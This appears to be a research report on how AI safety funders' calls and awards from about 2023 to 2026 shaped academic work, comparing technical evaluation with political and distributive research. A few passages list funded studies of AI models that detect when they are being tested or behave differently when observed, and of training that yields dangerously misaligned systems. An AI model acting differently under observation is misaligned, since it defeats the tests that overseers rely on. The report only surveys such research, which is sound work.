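Schmidt Sciences mainly restricted the methods applicants could use, while Coefficient Giving's governance call restricted the harms they could address. Based on the wording of the calls, the table shows how each funder would probably treat proposals on wages, the power of AI companies and dangerous capabilities.

| Proposal | Science of Trustworthy AI call | AI governance call |
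|---|---|---|
| Measure how AI affects office workers' pay | No | Only if the effects could be transformative |
| Argue that AI companies hold too much power | No | Only if linked to a catastrophe |
| Find ways for AI companies to cooperate on safety under antitrust law | No | Yes |
| Test whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack | Only with a good argument for the test's validity | Yes |
| Check whether such tests predict real attacks | Yes | Yes |

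The wages study has a better chance in another Schmidt Sciences programme, AI at Work. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* offers early-career economists and other quantitative social scientists up to $200,000 for field experiments and quasi-experiments, which compare groups that differ by circumstance instead of random assignment. Schmidt Sciences (2026) lists wages and employment among the subjects of that programme's latest grants. The funder therefore does support research on distribution, but outside its safety call and again only with certain methods. An economist could get a grant to measure how much of the saving from AI goes to workers, but would find it hard to get one to argue how much they deserve.

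Coefficient Giving also offered funding for work on AI and jobs outside its safety calls. The University at Albany's *Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* describes a 2026 call that includes helping emerging economies cope with disrupted labour markets.

The calls left less room for research on corporate power. The Schmidt Sciences call's restrictions on method exclude a political philosopher who asks by what right a few companies control such important technology. In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA, Google DeepMind and Google's philanthropic arm in a call for technical research on interacting AI agents, worth up to $10 million according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* puts "Agentic inequality and power concentration" out of scope.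 It specifically rules out technical ways to reduce differences in who can deploy capable agents, such as a way to give poorer users access to equally capable ones.

The reason given is that such work, though related to multi-agent safety, forms "a distinct agenda". Excluding it is a reasonable way to keep a $10 million call manageable. Researchers could still propose tests of whether groups of AI agents can accumulate resources and influence, but not work on how to spread the power to deploy those agents more evenly. Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in the exclusion, as one of the companies whose power a critic would study, though there is no evidence that it asked for it. This is the clearest case in either funder's calls of a limit on the political subject itself, because researchers could not have made such a proposal eligible by changing its method.

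Coefficient Giving's governance call was more open to research on power. A lawyer could study whether antitrust law stops AI companies from agreeing to delay a dangerous model. A political scientist could probably get funding to study how a company might use advanced AI to seize control of a government, since that would be large-scale misuse. The same scholar would have had trouble getting funding to study how dominant AI companies influence ordinary legislation, even though that is already a political question.

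Audits of dangerous capabilities were the work that most easily fit Coefficient Giving's requests. Its governance call lists them under both technical governance and company policy, and a separate call, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, published in early 2025, is devoted to them. By then the funder wanted tasks that take world-class experts days or more. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be convincing evidence that a model could cause serious harm. A cyber-attack benchmark would ideally cover an attack from start to finish and compare the model with specific kinds of attacker.

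The call also covers how outside evaluators can keep access to models as companies tighten security. This is partly a political problem, because a company that controls access can decide who gets to criticise it. Coefficient Giving mainly wanted infrastructure, audit protocols and rules for access, which engineers and lawyers could work on together.

Schmidt Sciences excluded catastrophic risk in 2024, so it would have rejected most of these audits that year. It may have applied the rule loosely, because *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a project on benchmarks for AI agents and cybersecurity among Schmidt Sciences' early grants. Under the 2026 rules, an audit that reports only what a model can do would be a weak proposal, but a study of whether audits predict real harm would be close to the centre of the agenda.

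A study of who should answer for the benefits office's mistakes would be ineligible under both funders' rules, because it isn't technical and because losing the rent money, however serious for the applicant, isn't a global catastrophe. Studying whether the model's explanations are faithful could improve the chances of funding from Schmidt Sciences, and studying liability for disasters caused by AI could improve them with Coefficient Giving, but either change would move the research away from its original question.

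## What the award lists show

AISI's first call allowed for a study of the benefits office, and one of the projects it funded comes close. A team from the University of Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin University won a systemic grant to work on the "ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the portfolio includes research on the risks of using AI in local government decisions, which is presumably this project. The project's title could describe testing the software, training the officials who use it, or asking who had the right to install it. Many funded projects are similarly ambiguous, so any count of them depends partly on how one classifies the unclear cases.

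### A count of 95 projects

For the count below, we used five award lists, which give titles but no abstracts. We counted each project once, by the question in its title, and used the funders' short summaries to settle some unclear cases.

A project counts as evaluation if its purpose is to measure or test an AI system, even if the researchers also promise a remedy. Projects meant only to build, explain or prove something go under "other technical". A project counts as political or distributive if it addresses a political or distributive question, whatever its method, so a mathematical study of how groups should vote on risks is political. The last column holds studies of the people and institutions around AI that address neither political nor distributive questions, such as research on staff training.

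| Award list | Projects | Evaluation | Other technical | Political | Distributive | People and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI systemic grants | 20 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| ARIA theory | 22 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARIA sociotechnical | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences, first round | 27 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Schmidt Sciences, inference-time computing | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
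| **Total** | **95** | **27** | **53** | **4** | **0** | **11** |

Technical projects make up 84% of the total. Evaluation accounts for 27 of the 80 technical projects, and would still account for slightly less than half if ARIA's theory teams were excluded. Only four projects are political, or ten if every doubtful case is counted as political.

The count excludes the Alignment Project, for which this report has only the six project descriptions discussed below, and the Challenge Fund, whose winners are not listed on AISI's grants page. It also excludes ARIA's software and applications teams and Coefficient Giving's grants. Judging by the calls for proposals, most of the missing AISI and ARIA projects are probably technical, while Coefficient Giving's governance grants would add some political ones.

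### Unions, judges and telecoms networks

Half of the 20 systemic projects are technical. One at King's College London evaluates how well groups of AI agents cooperate, and one at Coventry University studies the risks of using AI-generated data to develop driverless cars. A team at Imperial College London is working on confidential computing, so that people can run AI models without exposing private data.

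The other ten are about people and institutions. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads a project on how workplaces can counter systemic risks, which seems to be the project the UK AI Security Institute describes as AI risk training for union workers. Other projects cover AI agents in judges' decisions, disinformation that could cause public disorder, and high-hazard industries.

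Only one of the ten projects clearly counts as political under the rule, a project at the universities of East Anglia and Sussex with "accountability" in its title. The projects on local government, unions, judges and incidents could be classified either way. An incident investigation can establish who should be held responsible, or only which component failed. Training might help union members negotiate over an employer's use of AI, or only teach them to spot the AI's errors. AISI therefore funded between one and five political projects, at no more than £200,000 each.

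AISI had also asked applicants about the structure of the AI market, existing power dynamics and the value of workers to employers. None of the 20 titles mentions market structure or power dynamics, and the projects on workers are about skills and safety. AISI may have received no good proposals on these questions, or it may have rejected good ones.

Some scholars from outside engineering joined technical projects. The philosopher Ruth Chang works with the roboticist Nick Hawes at Oxford on "parity", her term for the relation between two options when neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose you can't decide between careers in law and music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year would make law the better choice, but for most people it would not settle the choice. An AI system that has to rank every pair of options will miss such cases, while one that recognised parity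 could refer them to a person. AISI describes this as improving AI decision theory. Philosophy is essential to the project, but the project is about how a machine should choose rather than who should be allowed to install it.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technologies at University College London, joined an engineering-led project on AI systems that work out where somebody took a photograph. The project assesses and reduces the privacy risks of these systems, so it counts as evaluation. Scholars like Stilgoe are the most likely to divide their time differently because of a grant. The list doesn't show whether this project replaced some of his governance work or brought engineers into it.

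### How economists take part in the Alignment Project

*Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists four subjects that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invited economists to study through the Alignment Project: what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal, how to manage an agent with unknown abilities, how to model the limits on its reasoning, and how AI systems might collude or make commitments. The list does not include wages, profits or the division of AI's benefits.

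One suggested problem starts from a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about paying somebody whose options you don't fully know. Suppose a worker can produce £100 of output through effort that the worker values at £9, but may also have options the employer has never thought of. The employer pays the worker 30% of whatever the work produces. Doing the expected job leaves the worker with £21, so the worker will choose something else only if it leaves at least as much. That requires an output of at least £70, of which the employer keeps £49. More generally, if the worker's share is *α*, the expected output *y* and the cost of effort *c*, the employer can count on at least

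$$(1-\alpha)\left(y-\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)$$

In this example, a share of 30% makes the guarantee as large as possible. Carroll showed that no more complicated contract would do better.

The guarantee fails if the worker can do serious damage. For example, the worker might have an option that takes no effort and is equally likely to produce £160 or cause a £1,000 loss. A worker who gets 30% of the output and can't be fined will take this option because it earns them £24 on average, while the employer loses £444 on average. AISI wants economists to find the best arrangement when the agent is an AI system that might have such options, given that reducing the chance of harm can also make the system less useful. They can solve this problem without deciding whether 30% is a fair share.

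Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the best-known economics project in the portfolio. They work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to act as the designer wants, and on information design, the study of what each participant should know. One part of the project models how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time. Another part is about memory, because developers can deliberately make an AI system forget things and so create incentives that would be impossible with people.

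The project is a borderline case because AISI says it will also help design institutions and "rules of the game" for deployed systems, and institutions are a political subject. It is classed here as technical because mechanism design normally takes the designer's authority and goals as given, though the results could matter to a regulator.

AISI's suggestions for economists cite work by Bergemann and Morris from 2005 and 2019, so their methods, though not their subjects, were already very close to what AISI was asking for. Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* discusses a new working paper by Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Morris on governing an agent whose abilities and aims are partly hidden. The paper's subject closely matches the grant's, but that doesn't prove the grant paid for it. If AISI did steer these economists, it most likely drew them from other applications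 of the same theory rather than from political research.

The other five projects are more clearly technical:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.
- Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
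- John Duchi leads a third Stanford project, on the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.
- Three researchers at an institute in Tübingen are studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them, as ELLIS Institute (2026) announced.

The last of these is evaluation. Duchi's project could raise the political question of whose preferences should count, but its published summary is about data. AISI chose three of the six projects to illustrate the portfolio's range, and the grantees' own institutions announced the other three, so the six are not a fair sample of the 60.

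### ARIA's mathematicians and its six sociotechnical teams

The 22 theory teams listed by ARIA are the most uniform group in the count. All work on mathematical languages for describing systems and proving things about them, and only eight of their titles mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" could be the title of a project with no connection to AI. "Philosophical Applied Category Theory", by the philosopher David Corfield, comes closest to being a borderline case, but its philosophy is about mathematics.

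ARIA required the teams of mathematicians it funded to contribute to a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages the programme would use. This probably changed their work more than you would guess from these titles, which might look like continuations of what they were already doing. They would have had to give up other mathematics to work on the definition.

The sociotechnical teams are much more varied. Three of the six projects ARIA lists are political. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is studying how to combine people's preferences about safety. Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on public deliberation about what AI systems must do. Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations is designing ways to govern organisations that develop advanced AI.

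The project on privacy-preserving verification, led from the University of Birmingham, is technical. The remaining two are harder to classify. "Law-following AI" could be about training AI systems to obey the law or about limiting what powerful people can do with them. "Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society" would build a new research community but does not indicate which questions that community would study.

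ARIA's call included the problem of how to share the benefits of automation justly, but none of the six titles addresses it. The list doesn't show whether anyone proposed a project on the problem.

Non-profits and think tanks lead four of ARIA's six sociotechnical teams, while 16 of the 22 theory teams are at universities. ARIA therefore paid for political work without drawing many academics into it. One of the few academics in the sociotechnical group, Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, also leads a theory project on proof certificates.

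If ARIA divided the £3.4 million equally, its three political projects together received about £1.7 million. Adding five systemic grants at the maximum size would bring the total to £2.7 million, a tenth of the sum announced for the Alignment Project.

### Schmidt Sciences and the researchers who also work on policy

Schmidt Sciences (2025) says its first 27 grants total more than $10 million, an average of roughly $370,000 each. Fourteen of the projects are evaluations, including two on contamination, which happens when a model has already seen a test's questions in training. In the second round, on inference-time computing, eight of the 20 projects are evaluations. The higher share in the first round is expected, because that call was mostly about flaws in benchmarks.

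The boundary between evaluation and other technical work is easy to dispute. "Mechanistic Interpretability to Detect Test Set Contamination" uses methods for looking inside a model, but it counts as evaluation because it helps people judge whether a test is valid. "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents" could be about measuring reliability or improving it, and is classed as "other technical". A different reader might move five or more of the 47 projects across this boundary, but would find it much harder to call any of them political or distributive.

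The first grantees named by Schmidt Sciences include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for the book *AI Snake Oil*, which criticises exaggerated claims about AI. Another grantee, Aylin Caliskan, co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab. The lab announced that she received $300,000 to study whether language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing toward a conclusion one already favours (*Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026). It wants the research to make models fairer as well as more accurate. Both grantees could do either technical or policy work, so their publications would be a good place to look for displacement.

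Schmidt Sciences also funds scholars of AI's effects on jobs and politics, but a count of its safety awards alone would miss them. Its *Awardees* lists the labour economist David Autor and the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Baobao Zhang under a separate programme, AI2050.

Less evidence is available for the 2026 call. Schmidt Sciences promised decisions by that summer, but in September its project list still had no awards labelled as coming from that call.

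### Open Philanthropy's year of benchmarks

The strongest evidence of a shift toward evaluation is an October 2024 count of Open Philanthropy's grants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million of technical AI safety grants recorded that year, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarking. Most of that $19 million was connected to the call for benchmarks that the funder had issued in November 2023.

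The author downloaded the grants database, kept the grants on risks from advanced AI, removed those on policy and sorted the rest by subject. The author spent a few hours on this, classified most grants by name alone, and admits that there are "definitely errors". Large grants for general support are especially hard to classify this way, because it may be difficult to tell from an organisation's name what it spends the money on.

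The same count also shows a steep fall in money for all other technical safety work:

| Year | Technical grants other than evaluation |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1m |
| 2023 | $43.4m |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8m |

Spending on benchmarks cannot have been the only reason that grants for the other research fell. The annual total for that research fell by $51 million between 2022 and 2024, and even the $25 million that Open Philanthropy later reported spending on benchmarks for AI agents in 2024 would account for less than half of the drop. Any displacement was also within technical research, because the shares exclude policy grants.

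The funder's figure of $25 million is higher than the $19 million in the October count, which suggests that the database was missing some of the year's grants then. Open Philanthropy also warned that its database was becoming a less accurate guide to its work because the database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors provided about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes.

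The 68% share comes from 2024, an unusual year in which one large call for proposals dominated the grants. Open Philanthropy's $40 million technical call in early 2025 covered much more than benchmarks, so the 2024 share probably overstates the funder's interest in evaluation in its later grants.

### Who got through

Applicants to AISI's systemic grants and to the Alignment Project had almost the same chance of success. AISI gave the number of applications only as "over 300" and "800+", so the first and last percentages in each column are upper limits.

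| Stage | Systemic grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (27% of applications) | 101 (13% of applications) |
| Funded | 20 (24% of the shortlist) | 60 (59% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | 6.7% | 7.5% |

AISI made its selections at different stages in the two programmes. In the systemic programme, more than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted about a quarter of the applications. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist, and AISI chose about a quarter of it. In the Alignment Project, AISI's sponsors rejected seven out of eight applicants, but most of those they shortlisted got a grant. If AISI's preferences affected the results, they would have done so late in the systemic programme and early in the Alignment Project.

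The 7% success rate depended partly on how much money was available, not just on how many proposals were good enough. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's £5.6 million increased the number of already vetted projects AISI could fund, without changing how AISI chose them. At an average of £450,000 a project, that money would have paid for about 12 of the 60. Without it, the success rate would have been about 6% for the same applicants.

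That average assumes that AISI spent the whole £27 million on these projects, and the official accounts differ on whether it did. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as "now available" and promised a second round that summer. In August, AISI's website said that over £27 million "were awarded" to more than 60 projects in the first round. By then AISI had dropped the plan for a similar programme in 2026, so it may have spent money on the first round that was meant for the second. Alternatively, the later wording may be imprecise. If AISI had awarded only £20 million, the average grant would have been about £333,000, and OpenAI's money would have covered about 17 projects.

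### What the rejected applicants wanted

More than 280 applicants to the systemic programme got nothing, and the award list doesn't show what they proposed, so it is impossible to tell whether AISI favoured technical work when it chose the winners. Suppose that five of the 20 winning projects were political. If 30 of the 300 applications had been political, 17% of them would have succeeded, compared with 6% of the rest, and AISI would seem to have favoured political work. If 150 had been political, only 3% of them would have succeeded, compared with 10% of the rest, and AISI would seem to have favoured non-political work.

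The rejected proposals would also show how far the wording of the call had deterred applicants. If hardly any political theorists applied, the panel had little chance to choose them. AISI could clarify this without naming anybody by publishing the number of applications and awards in each discipline.

### What the winners would have done anyway

Some winners were clearly working on their topic before a particular grant arrived. Schmidt Sciences' first round included a project on guardrails as a step toward "a Cautious Scientist AI", and Bengio was among the grantees. A year later, LawZero won its Alignment Project grant for Scientist AI. The second grant may have made the work larger or faster, but it didn't create the idea. (Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which Schmidt Sciences said would guide its strategy. There is no evidence that the board chose the winners.)

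The Tübingen project on models that detect when they are being tested is a similar case. Two of its three researchers, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, also appear in Schmidt Sciences' directory as recipients of its safety grants. Schmidt Sciences' second round had already included a project on "Hawthorne effects" in reasoning models, which are changes in behaviour caused by being observed. Because the same people and topics recur, adding up awards from different funders overstates how many researchers received the new money.

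These examples suggest that at least part of the money went to people who already wanted to work on the funded topics, as Myers's results on biomedicine would predict. They are weak evidence about the average winner, since famous researchers with several grants are the easiest to trace. Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly lost would be a fairer test, and AISI should be able to identify those applicants from its review records.

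## Whether the published literature moved

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of AI safety papers that ten leading conferences accepted each year rose from 34 to 1,282. The rise was well under way before AISI or Schmidt Sciences announced their first awards, which is a reason not to credit the new grants with much of it. Papers on AI ethics nearly quadrupled over the same period, so safety research was not simply replacing them.

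These numbers come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), one of several recent studies that count papers by topic. None of these studies directly tests the effect of the grants, but they show what academics published before them and which topics grew afterwards.

### The literature before the grants

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) finished searching for papers for their review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it describes the field just before the new programmes. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed references from 11 influential papers to find more, and kept 383 of 2,783 candidates.

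These papers most often addressed the risk of "noise and outliers", as when an image classifier fails on a slightly corrupted photograph. The researchers most commonly built an algorithm and tested it on data. Frameworks for analysing AI systems, including benchmarks, were the third most common kind of contribution. Academic safety research was already heavily technical, and evaluation was an established part of it.

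The review can't show how much political research there was, because its authors excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. A political theorist writing about who should control AI companies would rarely give that motivation.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers by main focus, based on their titles and abstracts. Seven of the ten conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and the other three cover ethics and society. "Ethics" here means research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. "Safety" means research on aligning, understanding and securing highly capable AI systems. In 98% of cases, a second model agreed with the first on whether to keep a paper for closer study.

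| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| Ethics as a share of safety and ethics papers combined | 90% | 49% |

Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, despite the sharp drop in the last row. If they had only kept pace with the conferences, which nearly tripled in size, there would have been about 920 in 2025. Safety overtook ethics that year because it grew faster.

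Within safety research, too, a falling share of papers can be mistaken for a falling number. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how rational agents behave, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to less than 1% in 2025. Those percentages work out to six papers and eight papers respectively, although Silva writes that the topic "almost disappeared".

The 38-fold rise in safety papers also depends on the definition. Silva counts an attack on a language model as safety research but an attack on an image classifier as research on reliability. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore count as having moved into safety, even if their research question had changed little. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses a broader definition. Silva was able to match 1,882 of the papers it classifies as safety, and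 only 27% of those were in Silva's own safety category. With the broader definition, the 2020 total would have been higher and the rise probably much less steep.

### How many papers are political or distributive

Ethics papers are a poor proxy for political and distributive ones. Privacy is the largest topic among Silva's 4,226 ethics papers, with 949 papers. "Allocative fairness" is second, with 883. It is about distribution but includes a lot of work on measuring and correcting algorithms. More than two thirds of all the ethics papers rely on automated metrics.

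Three of Silva's groups are closer to political questions: accountability and transparency (194 papers), participation and power (194), and governance and law (183). Together they make up 14% of the ethics papers. A study of the benefits office would come under "public-sector AI", the main topic of only 25 papers in six years, or "contestability and recourse", the main topic of 70.

Silva gives no yearly count for these groups. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22%, so by a rough estimate the remaining topics grew from 120 papers in 2020 to 460 in 2025. The conferences devoted to ethics and society also grew, from 138 papers to 459. There is no sign in either figure that political research at these conferences shrank, although one small topic could have declined while the others grew.

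The closest thing to a sign of displacement comes from research on bias. *Whose fairness?* (2026) collected 692 papers. The yearly count rose from 53 in 2021 to 145 in 2023, then levelled off at 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, just as safety research began to grow rapidly. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) also found that the number of grants per paper on reducing bias was below its peak in the final year studied.

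Safety may have attracted people who would otherwise have studied bias. But research on a topic can also level off because the easier problems are solved, and grant records for recent papers are often incomplete. Nearly half of the 692 papers were about general methods for reducing bias, so even a real decline could have been mostly in technical work.

A more serious limitation is that much political research on AI appears in law reviews and books, not at computer science conferences. If a grant led a law professor to build a benchmark instead of writing an article, Silva's count might gain a safety paper but could not show that the article went unwritten.

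### Why most of the rise came too early

The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Researchers had submitted most of the 2024 papers by the middle of that year, but AISI did not open its first call until October, and Schmidt Sciences did not name its first grantees until the following February. Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks and its joint programme with NSF both date from 2023, so they could have funded a few of the 2024 papers. But Silva's count leaves out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, so it would miss many papers from the benchmarks call.

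The number then rose by another 702 in 2025. Even if all 20 of AISI's systemic projects and all 47 projects from Schmidt Sciences' first two rounds had each produced three safety papers for these conferences that year, they would account for only 201 of the extra papers, or 29%. That assumption is very generous, because many of the projects had only just started and half the systemic projects are not technical.

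The calls may also have influenced applicants who received no grant, but papers from the Alignment Project's applicants would mostly appear in 2026 or later. Silva collected papers from 2026 but excluded them because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

The funders may have favoured evaluation slightly more than the field did. Evaluation was a third of the technical projects in the award lists, or nearly half without ARIA's mathematicians. In Silva's safety papers, attacks on models, tests of dangerous abilities, tests of harm and outside audits make up about a quarter of the total, but adding the missing benchmark papers to Silva's set could remove the difference.

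### Other reasons to test AI systems

The simplest explanation for the growth of evaluation is that there were many new models to test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, includes 18,311 published between March 2023 and April 2026, or nearly 500 a month. If each of the 27 evaluation projects in the award lists had produced ten of these papers, those 270 papers would have made up 1.5% of the total. The grants therefore can't explain the volume, though they could still have paid for unusually influential tests.

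Each new model gives researchers a reason to repeat old tests and invent new ones. Silva links the growth of research on attacks, safeguards and alignment training to the release of chat models. Funders were responding to the same models, so evaluation research and grants would probably have grown together even if neither had influenced the other.

Conference deadlines favour work that researchers can finish quickly, such as automated tests, over long interview studies. About 94% of the safety papers in Silva's data use automated metrics and only 1% include studies of people, compared with 69% and 11% of the ethics papers. Conference growth alone explains very little of the increase in safety papers, because there would have been only about 100 in 2025 if safety had kept its 2020 share.

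AI companies also influence what academics can study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares five companies with six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. Academics may have followed the companies into testing, but they also became the only ones researching ethics and bias.

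The same study shows how companies can influence what academics study without paying them. The companies have detailed records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, while outsiders have little more than the models themselves, a few old collections of conversations and news reports of failures. Anyone with access to a model can test it, but a researcher who wants to know whether caseworkers defer to its recommendations would need records that the vendor or the office could refuse to share. The study suggests giving academics limited samples of the companies' records, which would make it easier to study AI in use, whatever topics funders prefer.

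Company money is also an older influence. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) found that 58% of academics working on AI ethics were looking to large technology companies for funding. It argues that this funding can change what researchers study even if nobody means to manipulate them, because applicants adapt their proposals to the companies' views.

Regulators also created demand for evaluation. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) traces a shift in European Union documents between 2018 and 2025, from ethical principles to enforcement, risk classification and technical compliance. Rules that treat some systems as riskier than others require a way to identify the riskier ones. Research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, also fits this explanation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies,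 and the number published each year grew slowly until 2023 and sharply from 2024.

Regulation may also have influenced which tests researchers chose. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) screened titles and abstracts from a collection of more than 93,000 records. It describes technical AI governance as developing quickly but unevenly around the problem of making advanced systems measurable.

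Of these explanations, new models best fit the timing and the scale. Regulation and access to data help explain why researchers studied the models by testing them. Separating a grant's effect from these other influences would require a comparison group that faced the same models, conferences and companies. AISI's systemic grants allow such a comparison because only researchers at UK organisations could lead them. If British researchers did more work on systemic safety from 2026 and similar researchers elsewhere did not, the grants would be a likely cause. But with only 20 projects, the effect may be too small to detect.

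### From a grant to a paper

Acknowledgements connect money with research more directly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used them to study nearly 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences. The share funded by industry rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. The same method would work for the new safety grants once enough papers exist.

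It would miss many of them, though. Between 2018 and 2022, 53% of the machine-learning papers in the study had no recorded funder, and some of their authors probably had grants they didn't mention. It could also miss some because AISI and Open Philanthropy changed their names in 2025, and because some systemic grantees may thank UKRI, which ran the peer review.

Even a clear funding acknowledgement doesn't show that the grant changed a researcher's topic. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), which uses acknowledgements to study AI in science, warns that researchers with particular aims may seek out particular funders. It found that papers thanking OpenAI for credits were more likely to use the company's GPT models, but the credits may have gone to researchers who already planned to use those models.

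*AI Safety for Everyone* shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge a grant to Kasirzadeh from AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme separate from its safety calls, as well as money from UKRI's arts and humanities council. The AI2050 grant's number begins with 24. If that means the grant was awarded in 2024, they had chosen their subject and finished their literature search before the award.

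They stayed with the subject afterwards. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares 3,555 papers on safety and ethics. By then Kasirzadeh was affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Carnegie Mellon University. If her topics change, it will be hard to tell whether the grant or the company was responsible.

A paper can also look like the product of a programme that didn't fund it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses social choice theory to work out how the public could control AI development, beginning with whether anyone should build a system at all. The people affected by software that filters job applications, for example, could each propose a limit on its bias, and the median would be binding. If five people proposed 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, the limit would be 3%, and the person who said 10% could not raise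 it by saying 50%.

This closely resembles what ARIA asked social scientists for in October 2024. But the only funders named in the paper are Austria's science fund and its research promotion agency. Anyone who counted papers on this topic after ARIA's call would wrongly attribute this one to ARIA. Neither of these two examples shows how often the new grants changed a researcher's plans.

### People who connect the two fields

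Displacement is most likely among researchers who work close to both safety and ethics, but few do. In *Bridging the Gap*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95% of the safety and ethics papers they studied did not seriously engage with the other field. Even when both fields covered governance, ethics papers treated it mainly as a way to assign liability and hold people accountable, while safety papers focused more on keeping systems robust and reliable.

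*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found a similar division in who writes with whom. In a network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each, 83% of collaborations were within one field. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. Most of that concentration is normal for such networks, since the figure was still 53% when the researchers randomly shuffled the field labels. But the concentration means a grant programme could weaken the links between the fields by changing what a few dozen people work on, even while the number of ethics papers kept rising.

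## What other funders paid for in the same years

Papers on the ethics and governance of AI kept increasing after 2023, even though most of the new safety money went to technical projects. A narrow safety call holds back that research less if academics can get money for it elsewhere. Several other funders offered money for questions of power and distribution, but much of it went to non-profits, newsrooms and economists. In the United States, the government ended some politically sensitive research.

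### A British programme as large as AISI's

The closest British comparison is Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), which the University of Southampton leads and UKRI funds. It started in 2023 with £31 million for four years, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. According to RAI UK (2026), the total was £35 million by January 2026, almost the same as the £36 million that AISI's three funds offered.

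The programme's largest grants came from UKRI's call *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, which had a first deadline of 15 December 2023, six weeks after the Bletchley summit and long before AISI opened a fund. UKRI invited disciplines including law, philosophy, politics and sociology, and the issues it listed included bias, labour rights and social justice. It noted that people have few established ways to understand or control automated public services, or to get redress. A study of whom people can hold to account when they are refused benefits would therefore have fitted well. UKRI also said that the government had recently highlighted longer-term safety issues while short- and medium-term risks remained, which suggests that UKRI meant to cover some of what the new safety work left out.

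Each grant could be worth £2 million to £3.5 million and last up to 47 months, nearly twice the 24 months AISI recommended as an upper limit for the Alignment Project. Teams had to reserve a fifth of their money and time for joint work they would plan later. These terms suit slow research with uncertain results. But only British research organisations could apply, and UKRI rejected any bid that didn't combine technical and non-technical disciplines, so a political theorist could not have won a grant to write alone about corporate power.

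Three projects won about £3.5 million each:

- Marion Oswald at Northumbria University leads a study of AI in law enforcement, where a tool's error in one part of the system can have serious effects in another.
- Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London leads work on the limits of language models in medicine and law.
- Simone Stumpf at the University of Glasgow leads a project to build tools that let people without a background in AI take part in audits.

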